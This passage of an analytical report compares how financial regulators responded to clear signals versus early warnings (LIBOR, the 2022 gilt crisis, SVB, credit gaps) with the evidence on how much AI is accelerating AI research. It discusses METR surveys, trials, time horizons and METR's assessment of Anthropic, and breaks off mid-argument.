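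The distortion could also produce a false alarm. In mid-April 2008, after the *Wall Street Journal* questioned the accuracy of LIBOR, the British Bankers' Association said it would investigate, and LIBOR rose sharply on April 17 and 18. Banks were probably just making more honest submissions, but someone watching only the spread might have concluded that they were in more trouble.

Some officials knew about the problem at the time. On April 11, 2008, a Barclays employee told a New York Fed analyst that "we're not posting, um, an honest Libor", The Independent reported in 2012. Barclays supplied the transcripts of its calls, and the New York Fed (2012) said it could not vouch for their accuracy.

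It can be hard to tell whether a submission was false. The UK Supreme Court held in *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025) that a submission was a matter of opinion and could be false only if the person who made it did not believe it. The court quashed the convictions of two traders whose cases concerned trading profits, not attempts to hide a bank's weakness. The Barclays submissions look suspect even by this standard. A press release from the US derivatives regulator, the CFTC (2012), quotes an employee who told his supervisor in October 2008 that his figures would be "nowhere near the clearing rates for unsecured cash".

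Banks stopped making dollar LIBOR submissions in 2023. The main replacement is based on actual overnight loans backed by US government bonds, so it is much harder to fake. But lenders who hold good collateral hardly care whether the borrower fails, so the new rate contains little information about fear of default.

### The UK gilt crisis of September 2022

The UK government borrows by selling bonds called gilts. A gilt's yield is the annual return a buyer gets at the current price, so yields rise when prices fall. Pension funds hold a lot of 30-year gilts because they have to pay pensions decades from now. By 2022, many had also borrowed to buy more gilts, often through specialized funds.

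That was dangerous because rising yields could force the funds to sell gilts. For example, a fund might hold £100 of gilts, bought with £30 of its own money and £70 of borrowed money. A 30-year gilt that pays £4 a year is worth £100 when yields are 4% but only about £85 when they are 5%. That rise in yields would cut the fund's own money from £30 to about £15, while it would still owe £70. To restore its original ratio of debt to assets, it would have to sell about £35 of gilts or ask its pension funds for about £10.50 in cash. Pension funds often need days to raise cash, so many of these funds had to sell. Their sales pushed prices down and yields up, which forced further sales.

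On Friday, September 23, 2022, the UK government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. Yields on 30-year gilts rose from below 4% before the announcement to above 5% on Wednesday, September 28. According to Jon Cunliffe, then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, the rise over four days was more than twice as large as any other since 2000. That Wednesday, five days after the tax announcement, the Bank announced that it would buy long-dated gilts and began the same day. The 30-year yield fell by more than a percentage point within hours. The Bank ended up buying about £19 billion of gilts, far less than the £65 billion it had initially been prepared to spend.

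Long-dated gilts had yielded more than 5% for much of the 1990s, so that level was not alarming in itself. The rise was dangerous because it was so fast and because the funds had debts, which were not visible in the price. Cunliffe later told Parliament that fund managers had warned the Bank many funds were about to owe more than they owned and would probably have to start winding up the next morning. The Bank could see from the public price that something was badly wrong, but it learned of the deadline through private conversations.

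As with LIBOR, the selling had two possible causes, and both were probably present. Investors might have been selling because they distrusted the government's plans, and the Bank had no good reason to stop that. Funds might also have been forced to sell, a cycle that a temporary buyer could break. The large fall in yields after the Bank stepped in suggests that forced selling was a big part of the problem. The Bank limited its purchases to about two and a half weeks so that it would not end up financing the government.

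### What a bank's share price adds

A bank's share price reflects what investors think will be left for shareholders after the bank has paid everyone else, so it is very sensitive to losses. A bank with $100 million in assets and $92 million in deposits has $8 million left for its shareholders. If its loans lose $2 million in value, the loss equals 2% of its assets but a quarter of the shareholders' money.

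Share prices are public, change throughout the trading day, and are expensive to fake. Anyone who wants to keep a bank's share price artificially high has to keep buying shares from people who think they are worth less, and will lose money if those people are right. By contrast, Barclays could lower its LIBOR submission by typing a different number. The employee who spoke to the New York Fed said that the bank had begun under-reporting because its high submissions attracted attention and the "share price went down".

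A bank's share price can fall for reasons that have little to do with its survival. For example, if a bank issues new shares to raise capital, existing shareholders own a smaller part of it and may sell. A share price can also stay above zero when a bank is insolvent, because shareholders cannot lose more than they invested and would still gain if the bank recovered.

Prices respond to rumours too. On March 19, 2008, shares in the British bank HBOS fell by as much as 17% after a rumour that it had asked the Bank of England for emergency help. The Bank denied it, and the shares recovered most of the loss that day. The rumour was false, but HBOS did need a rescue that October, so the investors who sold were right to worry about the bank. An official watching the price in March could not have known whether the fall was an early warning or only the result of a malicious rumour.

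In March 2023, most banks whose share price fell by 20% did not have a run, but such a fall can help to start one. SVB's shares fell by 60% on the day of its run, and customers could see this as they decided whether to leave their money there.

In September 2008, the UK and US tried to stop share prices from falling by temporarily banning short selling of many financial companies' shares. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. The bans were meant to protect banks from speculators and rumours, but they also made share prices less informative, because investors who thought a bank was in trouble lost the most direct way to bet on it.

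## Why financial authorities acted fast after runs and slowly after warnings

In 2020, Federal Reserve examiners noticed that Silicon Valley Bank was managing its interest-rate risk badly, but they did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. When the bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Treasury agreed in about two days to guarantee all its deposits. The bank and its main regulator were the same in both cases, so weak institutions can't explain much of the difference in speed.

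### How a clear signal speeds up a decision

A clear signal helps officials decide quickly in four ways.

A bank run ends arguments about the facts. Examiners and bankers can debate for months whether a bank's model of its interest-rate risk is any good, but Silicon Valley Bank was indisputably out of cash on the evening of March 9, 2023.

A run also lets each official count on the others' support. A guarantee like the one in March 2023 needs votes from two boards and the Treasury Secretary's approval, and an official who proposes it alone risks looking like an alarmist. That risk mostly disappears when every official has seen the same outflows and knows the others have too.

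Financial markets also give officials a deadline. A failed bank's customers will want their money on Monday morning, so officials who hope to prevent more runs have to announce something by Sunday night. Without a deadline, waiting is always easy to defend because there will be better evidence next month.

Finally, a run changes which mistake brings more blame. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *A* the blame for acting when there was no need, and *W* the blame for waiting when there was. The expected blame is (1 − *p*)*A* for acting and *pW* for waiting. An official who cared only about blame would therefore act if

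p > A / (A + W)

If needless action brings three times as much blame as a mistaken delay, the official has to be more than 75% sure before acting. If a mistaken delay brings nine times as much blame as needless action, being more than 10% sure is enough. Most officials also care about the public, but the formula shows how the same person could reasonably demand strong evidence in February and very little in March.

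### The bank holiday of March 1933

On February 14, 1933, the governor of Michigan closed the state's banks for eight days because a large Detroit bank was about to fail. Depositors in other states feared that their own governors would do the same, so they withdrew cash. Meanwhile, people who expected the incoming president, Franklin Roosevelt, to devalue the dollar were exchanging dollars for gold. The Federal Reserve Banks had to hold gold worth at least 40% of the banknotes they issued. By the end of the first week of March, the New York Fed's gold holdings had fallen below that minimum.

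The signal was very clear, yet President Herbert Hoover did not close the banks, even when the Federal Reserve Board urged him to on his last night in office. He had considered using a 1917 wartime law but doubted that it gave him the power. He also wanted Roosevelt to share responsibility, which Roosevelt refused to do before his inauguration. Early on Saturday, March 4, the governors of New York and Illinois closed the banks in their states. Most other states had already closed theirs or limited withdrawals.

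Roosevelt took office that day, and at about one o'clock on Monday morning he used the same 1917 law to close every bank in the country. Congress received a banking bill on Thursday and passed it the same day, although most members of the House had not seen a printed copy. Banks began to reopen the following Monday. The economist William Silber found that within two weeks people had returned more than half of the cash they had withdrawn before the closure.

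The loss of gold and cash meant that the government had to act that weekend, but the change of president determined when it did. Hoover and Roosevelt both knew about the losses, but only Roosevelt acted. Hoover had lost the election and would have been closing the nation's banks as his last act, on doubtful legal authority. Roosevelt had a fresh mandate and could blame the crisis on his predecessor.

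### The bailout votes of 2008

On September 20, 2008, five days after Lehman Brothers failed, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked Congress for $700 billion to buy troubled mortgage assets. The interbank spread had already passed its earlier record, and investors were pulling out of money market funds, which many savers treated like bank accounts. Paulson and the Federal Reserve's chairman, Ben Bernanke, considered this reason enough to act. These signs meant little to most voters, many of whom saw the plan as a gift to Wall Street. Every House seat was up for election about five weeks after the chamber's first vote on the plan.

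The House rejected the bill on Monday, September 29, by 228 votes to 205. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies' share prices, fell 777 points that day, or 7%, its largest one-day fall in points up to then. The Senate passed a revised bill on Wednesday, and the House approved it on Friday, October 3, by 263 votes to 171.

The fall in share prices probably changed some minds. People who had never heard of an interbank spread could see that their retirement savings had shrunk, and calls to members' offices, which had been overwhelmingly hostile, became more mixed.

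However, the bill had changed between the two House votes. The Senate had added tax breaks that many members wanted and raised the limit on deposit insurance from $100,000 to $250,000. Share prices had also recovered more than half of Monday's loss by Tuesday evening. Twelve switched votes would have reversed the first result, and the bill gained 58, so the shift was broad and not just the result of a few bargains. Still, the effects of the crash and the additions cannot be separated. The crash better explains why congressional leaders brought the bill back within days, while the additions gave members a respectable reason to change their votes.

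Share prices also did not indicate the right remedy. The Dow closed lower on the day the bill passed than on the day of the crash. On October 14, the Treasury announced it would put $250 billion of the money directly into banks as new capital, which was not what Paulson had originally proposed.

### The weekend of March 10 to 12, 2023

In *Preliminary Review of Agency Actions Related to March 2023 Bank Failures* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reconstructed the decisions that followed SVB's failure. Officials began talking informally on Thursday evening about whether the damage might spread. On Friday, the FDIC followed its ordinary procedure, moving SVB's insured deposits to a temporary bank and drawing up a list of 24 possible buyers. Late that afternoon, the Federal Reserve warned the FDIC that Signature Bank was overdrawn.

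Staff started work on an exception to the ordinary procedure on Saturday. On Sunday, the Federal Reserve's governors met at 1:30 p.m. and voted unanimously to recommend it, and the FDIC's board did the same by 5:20. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen approved it at 5:56, and the public announcement followed at 6:15.

Deposit outflows were at least a large part of the argument for acting. GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025) lists deposit outflows, depositor behavior and remaining borrowing capacity among the things staff monitored that weekend. Federal Reserve and FDIC staff argued that losses for uninsured depositors would intensify runs at other banks. They also had evidence of harm outside banking. Several of SVB's customers could not pay their employees, and on Friday some companies sold their claims on uninsured deposits for 90 cents on the dollar to cover wages.

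The FDIC also failed to sell SVB. It received one valid bid, which did not meet the legal requirement of being the least costly option for the insurance fund. The failed sale might have influenced the FDIC and the Treasury, but the Federal Reserve's governors had recommended the guarantee before bids were due.

Officials also had legal tools that Paulson lacked in 2008. They could act without a vote in Congress, and the law required the FDIC to recover its losses from banks through a special charge. Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) includes an estimate that uninsured depositors would otherwise have lost $16.7 billion. If covering those losses had required a House vote, officials might not have acted so quickly that weekend.

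Their practical preparations were much weaker. The FDIC was still reviewing SVB's first plan for its own failure, which did not list potential buyers for the whole bank. Signature's first plan was not due until June.

On Sunday evening, the Federal Reserve also announced the Bank Term Funding Program, which lent to banks for up to a year against safe bonds that had lost market value. Brookings' *What did the Fed do after Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank* (2023) explains that the discount window had until then lent no more than a bond's market value, and usually a little less. Suppose a bank owned bonds with a face value of $1 million that would sell for $850,000. With a 4% deduction, it could have borrowed $816,000 at the discount window. Under the new program, it could borrow the full $1 million without having to sell the bonds at a loss.

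The Federal Reserve may create an emergency lending program only in "unusual and exigent circumstances". Its staff cited the run on SVB and the outflows at similar banks to show that circumstances met this standard. The outflows therefore helped satisfy a legal test as well as persuade people.

Deposit outflows from banks outside the 25 largest slowed in the week after the failures and stabilized the week after that. GAO thinks the guarantee probably helped, but notes that nobody knows what would have happened without it.

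### Silicon Valley Bank before the run

The same officials had acted much more slowly on SVB's weaknesses before the run. The dates below come from the Federal Reserve's review of the failure.

| Date | What supervisors observed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2022 examinations | Weak management of interest-rate risk | Gave written advice or spoke to the bank |
| November 2021 | Basic weaknesses in planning for a cash shortage | Issued six findings, but did not change the ratings |
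| May 2022 | An ineffective risk-management program | Issued three findings |
| August 2022 | Weaknesses across the bank | Downgraded it for the first time since at least 2017 |
| November 2022 | Unreliable models of interest-rate risk | Issued a finding and planned another downgrade |
| February 14, 2023 | "Significant safety and soundness risks" | Briefed the Federal Reserve's Board, naming SVB as an example |

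Supervisors had not completed the second downgrade when the bank failed. They had also spent more than seven months on a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement in which the bank would commit to fixing its problems. The last draft was dated March 10, 2023, the day the bank closed. In one weekend, however, officials produced a guarantee that required two boards, the Treasury Secretary and the president, so the number of signatures needed does not explain the delay.

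All four advantages of a clear signal were missing. The facts were open to argument because most came from SVB's own models. The bank had been breaching its limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, its managers dealt with a breach by changing their assumptions about how long depositors would stay. Until that October, they told supervisors that rising interest rates would increase the bank's income. One of the supervisors' standard measures was also misleading because it counted SVB's large uninsured accounts as a stable source of money.

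The San Francisco Fed could change most ratings on its own authority, but in practice it sought agreement from the Board's staff in Washington. The Federal Reserve's review called the approach "too deliberative" and criticized the "continued accumulation of supporting evidence in a consensus-driven environment".

SVB's supervisors could always expect to know more at a later date. Federal Reserve Board staff let the San Francisco Fed's team delay its first ratings of the bank under a new system by six months. According to GAO, the San Francisco Fed also gave SVB seven extra months to correct one problem with its liquidity planning because the bank was making progress. SVB's first official stress test would have taken place in 2024.

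Staff also told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. In November 2021, some of them doubted whether it would be reasonable to change a satisfactory rating that was only a few months old. Starling, a consulting firm, found in a later review for the Federal Reserve that examiners thought it was personally safer to do nothing than to risk acting wrongly, according to *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026).

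The reviews disagree about the cause of this caution. The 2023 review attributed it in part to a policy change under Randal Quarles, then the vice chair for supervision, and to looser rules that followed a 2018 law. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026) reports that Starling rejected both explanations and, in its second report, blamed the division of authority between the Board and the regional Reserve Banks.

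Neither review was clearly independent. Federal Reserve staff carried out the first, which the Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes as rushed and limited in scope. Michelle Bowman, the current vice chair for supervision, hired Starling for the second. In a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026), senators objected that the firm seemed to have close ties to Quarles and that Bowman had voted for the looser rules. The reviews are most convincing in their shared finding that supervisors had the information well before the run and did not use it effectively.

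bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* points to a study done for the New York Fed after the 2008 crisis, which criticized supervisors for being too risk-averse and for delays caused by seeking consensus. The Fed's caution therefore predates the 2018 law. This counts against any explanation that relies on that law alone.

The warnings about SVB look clearer now than they did then. SVB had 31 open findings when it failed, but similar banks had around ten each, and most of them survived. Supervisors also issued many findings without addressing the main problem. EconoTimes' *BIS publishes speech on failures in Silicon Valley Bank oversight* (2026) reports that they raised 54 matters with SVB but never ordered it to change its holdings of securities.

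Ordering SVB to sell securities in early 2022 would also have been risky. When the bank did sell in March 2023, the announcement set off the run. An earlier sale would probably have gone better, because the losses were smaller and depositors were calmer. But everyone would have blamed the supervisors if it had gone badly, and they would have received little credit for a success because nobody would have known what they had prevented.

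Signature Bank was a similar case. Supervisors rate banks from 1, the best, to 5, the worst. The FDIC gave Signature an overall 2 every year from 2018 to 2021, despite repeated concerns about its planning for a cash shortage. It downgraded the bank to 5 on March 11, 2023, the day before the bank failed.

Congress had tried to prevent this kind of delay in 1991 with a rule that requires regulators to step in when a bank's capital falls below set levels. GAO warned in 2011 that capital is a lagging indicator and recommended that regulators consider triggers based on other signs of trouble, such as unsafe banking practices. Regulators considered such triggers but never added them. At SVB, the official measure of capital did not subtract the unrealized losses on its securities, so the rule did not require supervisors to act.

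### Why market prices were calm before 2007

Market prices did not give an earlier warning of the 2008 crisis. In January 2007, the VIX, an index of how much investors expect US share prices to move, closed below 10, near its lowest level since 1990. The Turner Review, which the UK's financial regulator published in 2009, noted that the cost of insuring large banks' debts reached a low in the early summer of 2007. The interbank spread also stayed low until August.

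Part of the reason is that many lenders had no need to look far ahead. A bank that made a three-month loan to Lehman Brothers in January 2007 got its money back in April, 17 months before Lehman failed in September 2008. A low interest rate was right for that loan, even though Lehman was becoming riskier. Many investors also assumed that governments would rescue the largest banks, which made those banks' debts look safer.

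Calm prices can also encourage banks to take more risk. Many banks limited their investments using value at risk, an estimate of the loss that they would exceed on only the worst 1% of days. If daily returns follow a normal distribution and average about zero,

value at risk = 2.33 × σ × size of the investment

where σ is the standard deviation of daily returns. Suppose a bank sets its limit at $100 million. If σ is 1%, it can hold about $4.3 billion of investments. If markets calm down and σ falls to 0.5%, it can hold $8.6 billion. When σ returns to 1%, the bank has to sell half of them, at the same time as every other bank with the same rule. The economists Markus Brunnermeier and Yuliy Sannikov call this the volatility paradox, because risk builds up while measured risk is low.

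Market measures also tend to be coincident indicators for a more general reason. If most investors became convinced that bank shares would crash next year, they would sell now, and the shares would crash now. A price can give an early warning only while the investors who see the danger are too few, or have too little money, to move it very far.

Some narrower markets reacted earlier. An index based on the cost of insuring risky mortgage bonds fell sharply in February 2007, six months before the interbank spread jumped. But officials would have had to know which price mattered. In March, Bernanke told Congress that the damage from risky mortgages "seems likely to be contained".

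### Credit gaps

Economists have therefore looked for warnings outside market prices. In 2002, Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organization owned by central banks, showed that financial crises often follow periods in which lending grows unusually fast compared with the economy. The usual measure is the credit-to-GDP gap:

gap = credit as a percentage of GDP − its long-run trend

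Credit here means the debts of households and non-financial companies. If those debts equal 160% of GDP and the trend is 152%, the gap is 8 percentage points.

In 2010, international banking regulators made the credit-to-GDP gap a guide for how much extra capital banks should hold during a lending boom. The suggested amount is zero up to a gap of 2 percentage points, then rises steadily to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets at a gap of 10 points. Because banks would have a year to raise the capital, the regulators wanted the gap to pass 2 points at least two or three years before a crisis, which is much more warning than the interbank spread can give.

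The weak point is the trend. In the example, a gap of 8 points implies extra capital of

2.5% × (8 − 2) / 8 ≈ 1.9%

If economists later revise their estimate of the trend for that quarter to 157%, the gap shrinks to 3 points and the extra capital to about 0.3%. Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl, then economists at the Federal Reserve, found in 2011 that later revisions to the US gap were as large as the gap itself. Most of the revision came from the trend, which is hard to estimate for the latest quarter without data from the quarters that follow.

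Mathias Drehmann and Kostas Tsatsaronis of the BIS replied in 2014 that revisions matter little as long as the estimates available at the time predict crises, which they have done quite well across many countries. This is a good defense of the gap as a forecasting tool, but it is less help to an official who wants banks to raise billions in new capital and whose critics can produce another reasonable trend that makes the gap disappear. The gap also misses some kinds of trouble. US credit was below its trend in 2022, so the gap gave no warning of the runs in March 2023.

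### How AI evidence compares

The evidence of AI acceleration looks much more like these early warnings than like a bank run. Estimates of whether AI research could accelerate itself rely on little data and depend on modeling choices, just as the credit gap depends on how its trend is estimated. AI companies hold most of the relevant information, much as SVB's managers controlled the models that its examiners relied on.

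Officials can also accept a warning about AI and still see no need to act. Anthropic may already have crossed its early warning threshold, for example, but METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. Similarly, SVB's supervisors issued six findings about the bank in November 2021 but still rated it satisfactory.

Officials deciding how to respond to AI acceleration face no deadline like a Monday market opening, and they risk more blame for acting than for waiting. If a government halts a training run, the company can point to the cost the same day, but the government may never be able to prove that it prevented anything. An official in that position would therefore want to be very sure before acting, and statistical evidence that experts still dispute is unlikely to make anyone that sure.

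## How AI research automation is measured, and why the measures disagree

Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research range from no speed-up to twelvefold. Many of the gaps shrink once it is clear what each estimate measures. Some measure hours or lines of code. Others measure uplift, the factor by which AI tools raise a researcher's useful output, or how fast a company's models are improving. These measures can differ because AI can help a researcher write code much faster without helping the company build a better model much sooner.

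### Asking researchers

The cheapest method is to ask people how much AI helps them. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders. The typical respondent thought AI made them three times as fast, but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable to their team, depending on how METR worded the question.

AI can make a task much faster without adding much value to the research. With AI, a researcher might take an hour to build a data dashboard that would once have taken two days, but the dashboard adds little if the project didn't need it.

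Even the answers about value are probably too high. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. METR was able to examine the work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees, who know how poorly people estimate these gains, gave the lowest answers of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the respondents may also have been unusually keen on AI.

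Surveys inside AI companies reach the right people but can be much cruder. In a May review, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports was poor evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

The twelvefold estimate also comes from Anthropic, where staff voted with emoji in informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In October, they estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model had sped up their own work about twelvefold. METR gave these polls very little weight.

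### Why controlled trials stopped working

Controlled trials can measure AI's effect without relying on people's impressions. In early 2025, METR ran one with 16 experienced open-source developers. It randomly chose which of their tasks they could use AI for and compared how long the tasks took. The developers were about 20% slower with AI but believed it had made them faster, overestimating its effect by about 40 percentage points on average.

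AI tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is weak evidence of their effect today. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with more developers and newer tools, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe its results as unreliable in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. AI probably helps these developers most, so a trial without them underestimates its effect.

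METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who volunteered. Some developers were now running several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long any one task took.

The best method for measuring uplift gets harder to use as the uplift grows. A company could order its staff to work without AI for a month, but if AI makes them several times more productive, the company would lose most of that month's output.

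### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Companies can count lines of code without asking anyone's opinion. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. In a July 2026 note, Kwa of METR estimated what this increase means for Anthropic's research.

Writing code is only part of a researcher's job. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time on it, and that AI had not helped with the other half. He then used a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function, in which

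uplift = M^β

where M is the increase in code output and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is √8, or about 2.83. Put another way, each doubling of code output raises research output by about 41%, and an eightfold increase is three doublings.

The same formula gives an uplift of about 1.9 if researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, and about 4.3 if they spent 70%. Kwa assumed 50% because most people he asked found it reasonable, and he admits to substantial uncertainty about it.

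Extra code might be useless without more thinking to go with it, so Kwa tested a more general formula in which code can be a better or worse substitute for other research work. The estimate hardly changed. If code is a poor substitute, researchers should shift their time towards the work that AI can't speed up. To produce eight times the code, they would then need each hour of coding to be about 23 times as productive. They would spend just 17% of their time coding, and the uplift would be 2.75. If code is a very good substitute, they would spend 95% of their time coding and produce only 4.2 times as much code per hour of coding, for an uplift of 3.07.

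A stronger objection is that each line of code may accomplish less than it used to. Developers in METR's early-2025 trial wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, although with so few developers the true figure could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. If Anthropic's code has the same proportion of extra lines, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 4.4. Kwa also thinks AI probably helps less with high-stakes code. Adjusting for both lowers the uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1.

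Researchers also write code with AI that they wouldn't have bothered to write before. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Some people may code more than their research needs because they find it more fun with AI.

The estimated uplift would rise from 2.83 to about 3.2 if AI also made the non-coding half of the job 1.3 times as productive. Kwa settles on roughly 2.5 for coding agents alone, but notes that others at METR disagree with him. He argues convincingly that producing eight times as much code does not mean producing eight times as much research. His exact figure is less certain, because only Anthropic can check how its researchers divide their time or how much of the code they needed.

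### What agent usage counts

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described how the company's researchers work with coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with limited supervision. The best-known figure was 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday in the research organization. Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that this figure measures how long the agents run, in eight-hour days. Three agents that run for eight hours count as three agent workdays, even if the researcher throws away everything they produce.

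OpenAI wrote that its researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, but it does not present the figure as a threefold speed-up. It said the overall pace of progress probably wouldn't keep up with these measures because AI research has many potential bottlenecks. For example, an agent can prepare ten experiments in an afternoon, but all ten may then have to wait for computing power.

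Agent usage and spending still help show how quickly researchers change the way they work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's heaviest users run up bills of up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. A company would be unlikely to tolerate that for long if it got nothing in return. But the researchers do not pay the bills themselves, so their usage is a poor guide to exactly how much the agents are worth.

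### Tests of what models can do

Another approach is to give a model tasks and see which ones it finishes. METR rates the difficulty of each task by how long a human expert needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on software tasks as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, or from less than a working day to more than a working week. The model succeeded at most of METR's tasks, so few were hard enough to show its limits. METR had also guessed how long people would need for some of the longest tasks instead of timing them.

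By November, METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research and development (R&D) were also getting harder to measure. This is partly because METR has to either pay someone to spend two months on a two-month task or guess how long a person would need.

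Some research work also has no known correct answer to check against. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They have improved fastest at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the result, so developers can train models by trial and error.

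The tasks that are easiest to test are often the ones AI does best. A model could score almost perfectly on them and still be bad at deciding which experiment to run next.

Companies can avoid some of this problem by recording how agents perform on their own work. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They handled 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a finished model. In September, OpenAI had announced that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern" that could do some tasks lasting several days. That announcement is consistent with the 46% figure because an intern works under human direction, and the figure covers only tasks that agents finished alone.

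Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with 80% time horizons (the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time) inferred from the same models' benchmark scores. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

Naam's comparison is a good reason not to read a time horizon as the length of a real project that AI can do alone. It is much weaker evidence against AI speeding up research, because an agent that fails one task in four may still save a researcher a lot of time if the failures are easy to spot and fix.

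### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR looked at how fast Anthropic's models were improving and then tried to work out why.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, just over 11 weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at two and a half full-time equivalents. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI usage. They did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR published its conclusions on November 5, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

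Most of the team concluded that, for well-specified tasks, the pace at which Anthropic's models were getting better had probably roughly doubled since the period between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI originally designed. The index combines many benchmarks into a single score for a model's ability. It can track progress for longer than one test can, because new tests can replace those that the best models have mastered. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

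The interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa notes, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other choices in the analysis, such as the assumed distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

Assumptions about difficulty matter because an index has no natural unit. Suppose a company's best score rises from 120 to 130 in one year and from 130 to 149 in the next. By this index, progress was 1.9 times as fast in the second year. If the hardest tasks are closer together in difficulty than the index implies, the second year's improvement might deserve only 11 points. Progress would then be 1.1 times as fast, even though the models answered the same questions correctly.

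Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR gave two possible explanations. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, in which case 1.4 may be a poor guide to Anthropic's own progress. Anthropic also had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which makes any later speed-up look bigger.

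Unreleased models strengthened the case for a lasting change in pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one big jump with Claude Mythos. Adding the newer internal models made that argument much harder to make and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR's team had apparently not expected a large speed-up, so the result is unlikely to be wishful thinking. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

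Explaining the speed-up was harder than measuring it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR thought, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, but that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's employees disagreed about the cause. One said hiring was probably the biggest factor, while another described trying many more ideas because AI had removed a day or two of work from each.

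If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.9-fold speed-up, progress without that contribution would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. There is better evidence that progress sped up than for how much it did, since all of METR's reported alternatives were above 1. But a 1.1-fold speed-up would be barely noticeable, while a 2.9-fold speed-up would mean almost three years of progress in one year.

### How much faster the researchers must be

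In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's result. Cotra reasons that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Researchers are responsible for only part of a model's improvement, and the rest comes from using more computing power for training. Cotra multiplies the gains from better algorithms and more computing power to get the growth in "effective compute". Suppose that in a normal year better algorithms make training four times as efficient, and the company also uses four times as much computing power. Effective compute then grows 16-fold. To double the pace, the company would have to fit two such years into one, for growth of 16 × 16 = 256-fold. If computing power still grows only fourfold, better algorithms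 must make training 64 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (4 × 4 × 4) in one year.

More generally, if A is the overall speed-up and s is the share of normal progress that comes from algorithms,

algorithmic speed-up = 1 + (A − 1) / s

For a doubling, this gives a factor of 3 if algorithms normally supply half of the progress, and 2.5 if they supply two-thirds. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because METR's result is uncertain.

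The next step is from algorithms to labour. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so making them faster does not speed up discovery by the same amount. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

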